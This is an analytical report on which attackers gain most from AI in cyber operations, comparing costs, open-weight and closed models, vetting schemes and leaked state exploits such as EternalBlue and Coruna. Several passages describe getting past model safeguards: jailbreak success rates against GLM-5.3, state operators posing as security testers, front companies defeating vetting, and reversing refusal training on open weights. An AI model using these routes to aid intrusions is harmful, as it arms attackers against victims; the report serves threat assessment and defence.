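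Lower costs make more organisations worth attacking. If an attempt has a 0.5% chance of earning a $60,000 ransom, it brings in $300 on average. A criminal who spends $500 of labour on each attempt loses $200 on average, so small and unpromising organisations are fairly safe. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $20, the criminal earns $280 on average and has a reason to make thousands of attempts. Attackers who run their agents on stolen access to AI models pay even less.

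Speed partly makes up for the noise. The FBI found that some Artex intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access. A security team that takes eight hours to act on an alert would be too late to stop them, though it would stop an intruder who needs two days. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) therefore advises organisations to automate basic responses, such as isolating an affected computer. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI.) The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but warns that future frameworks may be quieter.

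The FBI goes further than the NCSC on who benefits. Its November alert warns that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, and Cisco Talos agrees that such frameworks lower the skill threshold. This is compatible with the NCSC's observation about tools. Anyone can download a scanner, but a beginner may not know how to use it or what to do with the results, so a framework that operates the scanner may help that beginner a great deal even if it provides no new tools. It is plausible that frameworks help beginners in this way, but neither of the two campaigns the FBI describes is known to have been run by a beginner.

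### The attempts that nobody reports

Nobody has published a count of victims by type of attacker. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI's December notice did not name any victims or give the number of incidents. Investigators usually discover an intrusion before they identify who carried it out, and they may never learn how skilled that person was.

People can also easily blame AI for too much. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence linked Artex to the outages that hit Microsoft 365 and American air traffic in the week of the FBI's November alert, or to the problems at large US banks a few days later.

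Reports of attackers who tried AI and failed are even scarcer. If 1,000 beginners and 100 established criminals tried an AI framework, and 10 beginners and 30 criminals succeeded, a reader of the case reports would see 40 successful attackers, a quarter of them beginners, and might conclude that AI had made beginners dangerous. The 990 beginners who failed would not appear. If five of the beginners and 20 of the established criminals would have succeeded without AI, then AI doubled the beginners' success rate, but only from 0.5% to 1%. It raised the established criminals' rate by half, from 20% to 30%.

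Some of the missing failures may be recorded in the attackers' own files. Artex stores its findings and progress as it works, and the Zhuhai operator's exposed files included logs of the agents' runs. Analysts have examined Artex installations controlled by attackers to see which AI models they used. With legal authority, investigators could use the same records to count how many targets each attacker tried, how many attempts failed and how often a person had to step in. Attackers who leave such records open to the internet are probably less careful than most, so the sample would lean towards unskilled attackers, whose failures are the hardest to find elsewhere.

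## Which models each kind of attacker can use

A beginner using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra may find that it refuses work it did for AISI with its safeguards off, while a state may have other options. A comparison of what AI adds for each tier therefore has to account for differences in the models they can use as well as in the attackers themselves.

### What criminals can reach

A criminal can use a public model with its safeguards on, use somebody else's account, or download an open-weight model.

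The strongest public models are closed, meaning only the developer holds the weights, and their safeguards can make them less useful to a criminal than a weaker open model. Suppose a closed model can complete 60% of a criminal's tasks but blocks 70% of requests, while an open-weight model can complete 40% and blocks nothing. If the blocking doesn't depend on a task's difficulty, the closed model completes only 18% of the tasks. Official comparisons may not reflect this effect of safeguards. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that British and American evaluators tested the US models without the safeguards that the public versions have.

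Open-weight models do little to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and resisting simple techniques doesn't show that a model would resist more sophisticated ones. The attacker who broke into Mexican government agencies had an earlier Claude model working against live targets within 40 minutes. Safeguards are probably better at stopping attackers who give up easily than those who persist.

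Stolen access lets a criminal use a model at the victim's expense, but it avoids only some of the safeguards. A thief can do only what the victim's account allows, so a key stolen from an ordinary business comes with ordinary restrictions. A key stolen from an approved security company might give access to a more permissive model, though that is an inference. The access also ends when the owner notices the bill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attack simulation with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so a thief whose victim notices after $2,000 of charges could have completed about 23 such runs. Some offers of resold access are fake, so buyers may get nothing for their money.

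Developers can't cut off access to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but running the largest ones takes more memory than a home computer has. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, they would take up 160 gigabytes and about 1.5 terabytes, while a good gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Most criminals would have to rent computers to run them, which creates a record with the hosting company. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. That finding concerned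 general ability, not hacking, but it suggests that a beginner with only a home computer waits longer for a given level of capability than a group that can rent a server.

### Restricted release

Developers withhold some models from the public. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it commercially, and instead gave it to selected partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The aim was to give defenders a head start. The value of that head start depends on how many of the flaws software makers fixed, and how many users installed the fixes, before attackers had a similar model.

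Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program vets security professionals whose legitimate work the ordinary safeguards would hinder. OpenAI's equivalents include Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI made more permissive and more capable in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

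These vetting rules stop beginners most reliably, because a beginner has no company, clients or professional history. An organised group or a state can try again under another name. If vetting catches 90% of false applicants, someone who applies once has a 10% chance of getting in, while an organisation that sets up 20 unconnected front companies has an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. It could also go through a real company. North Korea has placed workers under false identities at hundreds of foreign firms, and one of those firms might have approved access. I know of no confirmed case of an attacker getting in by either route. An elite intelligence service also has a good reason to stay out, because using the model would show the provider which systems interested it.

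The rules also shut out some defenders. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. That left little time for partners to find flaws, and even less for everyone else to install the fixes.

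### How long the delay lasts

Restricting a model's release delays attackers only until a model that anyone can download can do the same things. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. AISI compared open models with closed ones on short hacking tasks and in simulated networks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that Epoch AI builds from several cybersecurity tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general ability rather than cyber ability.

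| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026), hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, general ability | 177 days |

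AISI's and Epoch's hacking figures are closer together than they look. AISI counted from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch seems to have counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counted from release to release, that is a lag of four to five months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

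A single number also can't show the large differences between skills. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and completed AISI's 32-step company network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, but with so few attempts the two could be equally good at it. Kimi K3 was far behind at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that Kimi K3 couldn't reach the hardest levels. GLM-5.3 has since done better than earlier open models, but in Irregular's tests it succeeded at least once in only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

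An open model can be dangerous well before it catches up with the best models, because attackers who want to break into ordinary computers only need one that is good enough to do so. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

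### Taking hacking out of the training data

Constantin reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next open model, to make it less useful to attackers. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, so removing the material took away only about a sixth of the new model's improvement over K3.

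The effect of a drop from 90.5% to 81% depends on what the attacker needs. If an attack required five independent exploits, each as hard as a test task, the chance of getting all five would fall from 61% to 35%. If the attacker needed only one of three such exploits, the chance would fall from 99.9% to 99.3%. A criminal who will attack anyone usually needs only one of several exploits to work, while a spy targeting one well-defended ministry may need all of them. Attackers can also download DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so Moonshot's restraint lowers the success rate available to them by less than five points.

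A skilled team could probably restore what Moonshot removed. Z.ai states in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned language and code in general. GLM-5.3's results on exploitation tests were more than double those of GLM-5.2. K3.1 Pro is also Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Developers can therefore greatly improve a model's hacking skill without building a new one from scratch, and a team with the weights, suitable practice exercises and enough computers could try the same.

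This is an inference from what two leading laboratories did with their own models, and an outside team might do much worse. A state program or a rich contractor could supply the resources this takes, but a beginner has none of them. If somebody else publishes a model with the skill restored, however, a beginner doesn't need those resources, so filtering training data can preserve the gap between beginners and better-resourced attackers only until that happens. Refusals are an even weaker barrier. AISI notes that people who hold a model's weights can often reverse its training to refuse harmful requests, whereas they would have to teach it a skill it never learned.

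### What states can use

A state has every option that criminals have, plus several of its own. The public evidence for those extra options is mostly indirect.

| Route | What is on record | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | Anthropic caught two state-linked espionage operators using Claude | More careful operators use them too, and hide it better |
| Open-weight models | Suspected members of a China-linked group ran one on victims' cloud systems | Services run them on private networks, out of sight |
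| Domestic laboratories | Moonshot had a better hacking model than the one it released | A government has used such a model |
| Private fine-tuning | Z.ai improved a model's hacking by having it practise in controlled environments | An agency has trained a model on its own past operations |
| Front companies | Chinese state bodies buy hacking services from a private firm | Such firms obtain restricted AI models for their customers |
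| Theft of weights | RAND treats it as a serious threat | A state has stolen a leading model's weights and used them for hacking |

Moonshot's unfiltered model is the most concrete item in this table. A laboratory that weakens a model for public release will often have a stronger version in-house, and a government with influence over the laboratory could ask for it. On Moonshot's test, that government's model would score 9.5 percentage points higher than the one everyone else can download. That advantage is real but small compared with the 48 points that everyone gained when K3.1 Pro replaced K3.

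An intelligence service could gain more from privately fine-tuning a model on its years of records of which intrusions worked, which failed and what gave them away. No public laboratory has training data like this, and it might teach a model to stay hidden, the skill in which GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor. Outsiders can't tell whether any service has done this.

A state may not need to steal a closed model's weights to get much of its capability. The Decoder reports a US allegation that Moonshot trained on the outputs of a closed Anthropic model. If a domestic company can copy a foreign model's abilities this way and publishes the resulting model, its government can use it, but so can any criminal with a server to run it on. A state that stole the weights instead would have good reason to keep them to itself.

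### Paying for many agents

Attackers with the same model can differ in how many copies they can afford to run. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) costs $46 with GLM-5.2. Suppose one agent uses that many tokens every day, and an attacker spends the whole budget that RAND assigns to attackers at its level on running agents.

| RAND level | Budget | What it buys at $46 per agent per day |
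|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 1 agent for 3 weeks |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 1 agent for 7 months |
| OC3 | $1 million | 60 agents for a year |
| OC4 | $10 million | 600 agents for a year |

The gap between an amateur and a syndicate is very large even though both use the same free model, and cheaper models don't remove it. The same run costs only $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but AISI found that V4-Pro didn't get as far through the simulated company network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models.

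An attacker's budget starts to matter with the Firefox exploits. One exploit costs about as much as an OC1 attacker has to spend, leaving no money for a website to deliver it or a way to profit from the stolen data. A new exploit every month would cost about $12,000 a year, which is too much for most beginners but which an established criminal group could easily afford. An elite service with a stock of zero-days may have little use for these exploits, so on this evidence mid-tier groups gain the most.

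States can also run short of computing power. Constantin reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If a leading Chinese laboratory has trouble getting enough chips legally, a Chinese government agency that wants to run thousands of AI agents may have to compete with Chinese companies for chips.

### Two opposed arguments

One argument is that each new safeguard puts states further ahead of low-resource criminals, if refusals and vetting keep criminals away from the best models and states can do without those models.

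The case reports don't fit this argument well. The operators of GTG-1002, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state, posed as security testers to use Claude. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had an equally good model of their own. Some state-linked groups must therefore lose some capability when safeguards improve, which narrows the gap between them and criminals. The argument could still be right about the most capable state groups, because an AI company's records wouldn't include them if they used private models.

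The opposite argument is that open-weight models will soon make all of this irrelevant. Uren (2026) made this argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He interpreted a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer think it possible to keep these capabilities from malicious users. In October, after a run of critical software flaws that people began to call "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

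Uren is right about any fixed level of ability. Within six months of announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was describing a downloadable model with strong abilities of the same kind. But the best models had also improved. On Epoch's index in October, GLM-5.3 was 5 points behind Mythos Preview and 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Open weights give criminals the abilities that the best models had last spring. Those are more than enough against a company that hasn't updated its software, but may not be enough against one that defends itself with this autumn's models.

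A lead of a few months can also have effects that outlast it. If a state gets a new model six months before criminals do, and the model lets it run 100 operations a year instead of 20, the state can run 40 extra operations in that time. It does not lose access to the networks it is already in when criminals later download an equally good model.

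## Leaked state cyber weapons as a precedent

Before AI models could write exploits, other attackers sometimes obtained tools that only a rich state could build. These cases show who used such tools once someone else had done the hardest part of the work.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue is an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over a computer over a network without a password or any action by the victim. The NSA kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for several years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, then obtained the exploit and published it with other NSA tools.

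| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry starts spreading | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya starts spreading | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware in the form of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It infected more than 300,000 computers within days and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Loss estimates range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. English hospitals and GP surgeries cancelled about 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, limited the damage on the first day by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch.

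NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. White House officials' rough estimate of the damage was more than $10 billion. Maersk, Merck and FedEx together lost about $1.5 billion. There is no reliable count of infections, but Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

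The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The two most famous uses of the leaked exploit were therefore by other states, which already had capable hackers.

### What the exploit added

The $4 billion and $10 billion figures measure the harm from the attacks, not the uplift from EternalBlue. WannaCry has a good baseline, because the security company Symantec found that the same attackers had used an almost identical version between February and April 2017. That version spread using stolen passwords and reached only a few organisations. With EternalBlue added, WannaCry spread worldwide in a day, so most of its damage probably counts as uplift.

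NotPetya depended on the leak much less. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, but it also collected passwords from each computer it infected, which let it spread to patched machines. The Russians had also broken into the accounting software company without using anything the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Nobody knows how much of the $10 billion in damage NotPetya would have done with passwords alone, but if it was 80%, the leak added about $2 billion.

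### Criminals with the same exploit

Some criminals used EternalBlue before North Korea used it in WannaCry. By early May 2017, a program called Adylkuzz was using it to make other people's computers mine cryptocurrency. Once on a computer, Adylkuzz blocked further infections through the same flaw to keep out competitors, which the security company Proofpoint thought might have limited WannaCry's spread.

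Smominru, a larger cryptocurrency-mining network that spread partly through EternalBlue, had infected more than 526,000 computers by January 2018. Most owners would have noticed little beyond a slow machine and a higher electricity bill.

| Attack | Attackers | Computers infected | Attackers' income | Victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | North Korea | More than 300,000 | About $130,000 in the first month | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion |
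| NotPetya | Russian military | Unknown, probably tens of thousands or more | About $10,000 | More than $10 billion |
| Smominru | Unidentified criminals | More than 526,000 | Up to $3.6 million | No reliable estimate |

Smominru reached more computers than WannaCry and earned over 20 times as much, but did far less visible damage. Its operators made at most about $7 from each computer and had good reason to keep the machines running. The Russians wanted to disrupt Ukraine, so they destroyed what they reached. An assessor who knew only how many computers the exploit could open could not have predicted which of these outcomes would follow.

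Criminals also used EternalBlue for ransomware. Ransomware called Uiwix appeared within days of WannaCry. The operators of TrickBot, which gave criminals a way into company networks, later used the exploit to move between machines before a ransomware attack.

Beginners could also get EternalBlue, because researchers added a version to Metasploit, a free program for security testers, within weeks of the leak. But the large criminal campaigns that investigators documented came from crews who could manage hundreds of thousands of infected computers and profit from them. This fits the claim that mid-tier groups gain most, but it is weak evidence against gains for beginners because nobody counted the small attacks.

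### A Chinese group that did not need the leak

In 2019, Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had been using related NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's best guess was that Buckeye had built its own version from network traffic it recorded during an attack that used the NSA's tools. Buckeye also combined the tools with a zero-day that Microsoft did not learn of until 2018.

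A capable state could therefore learn from briefly seeing the weapon in use, while the miners and extortionists needed someone to publish working code. Buckeye used its copy against only a handful of targets, and few people outside the security industry have heard of it. If the Shadow Brokers had never published anything, outsiders might have concluded that the NSA's tools had not spread.

### The manager who sold his employer's exploits

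A recent case involved a sale rather than a public leak. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, the part of the US contractor L3Harris that develops exploits, and had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Lawfare. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* states that from about 2022 to 2025 he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

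Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises exploits to customers including the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million and the contractor's loss at $35 million. So the buyer could get this work for much less than the company lost, without employing anyone able to do it.

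The contracts also promised Williams regular payments for "follow-on support". Even a professional broker apparently expected to need help with the components, whereas anyone with modest skills could run EternalBlue once it was in Metasploit. Exploits stop working as software changes, and a thief who takes the code does not automatically get help from the people who maintain it.

On the day of the sentence, the US government imposed sanctions on the broker Operation Zero and its owner, according to Baker McKenzie. A Treasury notice reposted in MalwareTips' *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* states that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, but does not identify that user.

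### Coruna's route to criminals

Researchers have tracked one set of iPhone exploits through three kinds of owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete ways of taking over an iPhone when it visits a harmful web page. The kit works on iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Google's investigators captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put it on compromised Ukrainian websites and served it to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone, regardless of location. Smalley (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular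 people with spyware* that these criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

Each new owner of the tool chose targets less selectively. A spy who attacks indiscriminately risks exposing an expensive tool, but by late 2025 this one had lost much of its value for spying. In January 2024, almost two years before the criminal campaign, Apple had fixed the flaw that opened the newest phones on the list. The criminals' second-hand tool worked only on phones that had not been updated, but there were enough of those to make the campaign profitable.

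The criminals also had to add their own software, which searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, unlike a surveillance company's usual product. Google's investigators thought a language model might have written some of the comments in its code. If so, AI helped with the easier part, since the criminals already had the exploits. The same group once used a debugging version of the kit, which exposed the kit's internal names to investigators.

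Coruna's spread from spies to criminals is well documented, but its origin is less certain. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) cites press interviews with two former L3Harris employees who said that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Smalley treats the connection to Williams as direct. The dates fit, because the thefts began before Apple released the newest software Coruna can attack. But the Department of Justice has not named the exploits Williams sold, and Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the way the kit spread "unclear". Williams's part in the spread is therefore a plausible inference.

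### DarkSword and the advertisers

A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread faster. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that from November 2025, customers of surveillance companies and the same suspected Russian group used it against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. In March 2026 someone put a version on GitHub, where anyone could download it. By August seven or eight independent groups were using that code, according to *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026).

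Two groups that used the kit differed in competence, even though both had working exploits. The group that attacked Saudi users had a faulty loader, the program that chooses an exploit for each phone, and it sent some phones the wrong one. A Turkish surveillance company's version chose correctly and hid its traffic better.

Slow updates kept DarkSword useful. At the time of the leak, up to a quarter of iPhones still ran iOS 18, and some versions of it were vulnerable, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. Some owners avoided iOS 26 because they disliked its new design or AI features. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) states that the fixes first shipped in 2025, but the company did not extend the iOS 18 update to more devices until 1 April 2026, after the code was public.

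The criminals who have since done the most with these kits are skilled at online advertising. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that buys online adverts and sends people who tap them to pages that attack their iPhones. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein linked it to more than 480 advertising domains, with targets in over 47 countries. Its software checks each phone's version of iOS, picks one of up to four kits, and credits every stolen wallet to the sales channel that brought in the victim.

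MoldyRoost's operators did not write Coruna or DarkSword. They already knew how to reach large numbers of people and sell what they stole, and the kits handled the one step they probably could not have managed themselves. This fits the expectation that a mid-tier group gains when someone else supplies the skill it lacks. A beginner who downloaded the same kits would still need to find victims and a way to make money from the attacks.

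Criminals now seem to account for most of the spyware infections found by iVerify, a phone security company. Starks (2026), in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone*, quotes its finding that three in four detections in 2026 involved criminals seeking credentials and cryptocurrency. The figure counts infections, and a spy who reads one minister's messages may do more harm than a thief who empties a hundred wallets. The people who scan their phones are also not a random sample. Smalley notes that the number of consumers using the checks had quadrupled, and that two years earlier many users were prominent people with reasons to suspect spyware.

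### How far the comparison with AI holds

The precedent is most useful for showing who picks up a capability when it becomes cheap. In these cases, it was mostly states with a grudge or a need for money, and criminals with a working business. An AI model that writes exploits should attract the same groups, because it removes the same obstacle. The lower cost is one reason to expect more of them. iVerify's co-founder, quoted by Schneier, estimates that Coruna took millions of dollars to develop. The downloadable model GLM-5.3 has produced working Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each. These costs are not directly comparable, because a Firefox exploit is only part of what an attacker needs to take over a fully protected phone.

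Leaked exploits become a weaker precedent for AI over time, because a leaked exploit loses value as people install the patch, while a model can help write another. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. A single exploit works on all the originally vulnerable computers in the first month, half in the second and a quarter in the third, which adds up to about two months of full access over a year. An attacker whose model produces an equally good exploit for a new flaw every month has full access for all twelve months.

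Defenders can use models too, and this is the largest difference in their favour. They learned of one flaw from EternalBlue's publication, whereas they can use a model to search their software for others and write the fixes. If faster fixes meant that owners patched half of the remaining unpatched computers every week instead of every month, the twelve exploits would give attackers the equivalent of between five and six months of full access. That is less than half as much as with monthly patching, but still nearly three times as much as from the single leaked exploit.

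Attackers can adapt leaked tools to some extent, however. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can combine them with newly found flaws. MoldyRoost's exposed code includes a branch for phones that Apple had already protected against DarkSword, but some files the branch needs were missing, so Roshan and Stein could not confirm from the code alone that every part worked. iVerify's co-founder told CyberScoop that AI makes exploits easier to customise. A group with an old state tool and a good model may therefore be more dangerous than a group with only one of them, because the tool contains methods that the group might not find using the model alone.

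A model may also require more of its user than a leaked weapon does. WannaCry needed no operator after its release, and a framework that runs AI agents comes closer to that than a chatbot does. If such frameworks become as reliable as a good exploit kit, the history of EternalBlue will be a better guide to how they spread than criminals' early experience with chatbots.

Stolen or published model weights are the closest parallel to a leaked exploit, because nobody can recall the copies. But there is no equivalent of Microsoft's patch for weights. A software maker can fix a flaw that a stolen model finds, but the thief still has the model and can use it to look for more. Williams's case also shows how weights might get out, since he was a senior manager with authorized access to the network he stole from.

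Even a head start much longer than the two weeks Z.ai gave defenders with GLM-5.3 may not be enough. Windows users had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Many large companies still had unpatched computers, despite six weeks of worldwide news coverage between the two attacks.

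## Government and expert judgements of who gains most

The criminals who profited most from leaked iPhone exploits already had working businesses. Many officials and security companies expect AI to have a related effect by giving more attackers the capability of a mid-tier group. This expectation can mean two different things, and evidence for one may be of little use in judging the other.

### Two claims about the middle

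One claim is that AI lets people with little skill run attacks that used to take a competent team. Another is that it lets mid-level attackers, such as ransomware groups and smaller states, do some of what only the best-funded intelligence services could do before.

Suppose there are 10,000 beginners, 200 mid-tier groups and 10 elite programs. If AI raises 1% of the beginners to the middle tier, that tier grows from 200 to 300. If it instead raises 10% of the mid-tier groups to the top, the elite tier grows from 10 to 30. Small firms would face more attacks from the 100 extra mid-tier attackers, mostly ransomware of a familiar kind. The 20 extra elite attackers would matter more to a ministry or a power company, whose defences may already stop ordinary criminals.

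Attack statistics can easily make gains by beginners look like gains by established mid-tier groups. If 100 beginners join 200 mid-tier attackers, and each attacker at that level hits ten organisations a year, the number of mid-tier victims rises from 2,000 to 3,000. An analyst who sorts attackers by what they do now might report that mid-tier groups had gained 50%, although no established group had improved.

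### The NCSC's table of 2024

In January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, the NCSC published assessments of how AI would affect attackers. It expresses likelihood with a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
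| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not, and between 10% and 20% of forecasts rated "highly likely" should turn out wrong.

In 2024 the NCSC rated the uplift it expected AI to give each group of attackers on each task over the next two years. From lowest to highest, its scale runs minimal uplift, moderate uplift, "uplift" and significant uplift. The table below numbers these 1 to 4 and uses 0 for no uplift.

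| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing, other social engineering and passwords | 3 | 3 | 4, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Uplift is a realistic possibility | 1 | 2, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
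| Exfiltration | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The table gives little support to the idea that mid-tier groups gain most. Their ratings were not clearly higher than the top group's for any task, and beginners got the highest ratings for reconnaissance and social engineering. But the NCSC expected AI to give beginners no help with moving through a network. It forecast that they would break into more devices and accounts, which falls well short of running complete attacks as a mid-tier group does.

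The NCSC also judged that highly capable states are almost certainly "best placed" to use AI in advanced operations. Such a state could still gain less from AI than a beginner who started with almost no capability.

In 2024, the NCSC thought AI could produce malware that evades detection only if it was trained on good exploit code, and saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of this code. It also thought it highly likely that only attackers with good data, expertise and money would manage the more sophisticated uses of AI.

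### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, has no table of uplift by tier. It shifted emphasis from phishing to finding and exploiting software flaws, which the NCSC thought highly likely to be the most significant development. The NCSC still believed that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

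The NCSC also predicted that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools, then rent the unlocked versions to weaker attackers. Beginners would gain "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic information-gathering and disruption. If that is right, skilled criminals would benefit from both using the tools and renting them out. Mid-tier groups could then gain the most income even if their customers gained the most capability.

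In November 2026 the NCSC published its assessment to 2028 and an annual review with forecasts for the same period. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then.

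The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, singled out China as "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

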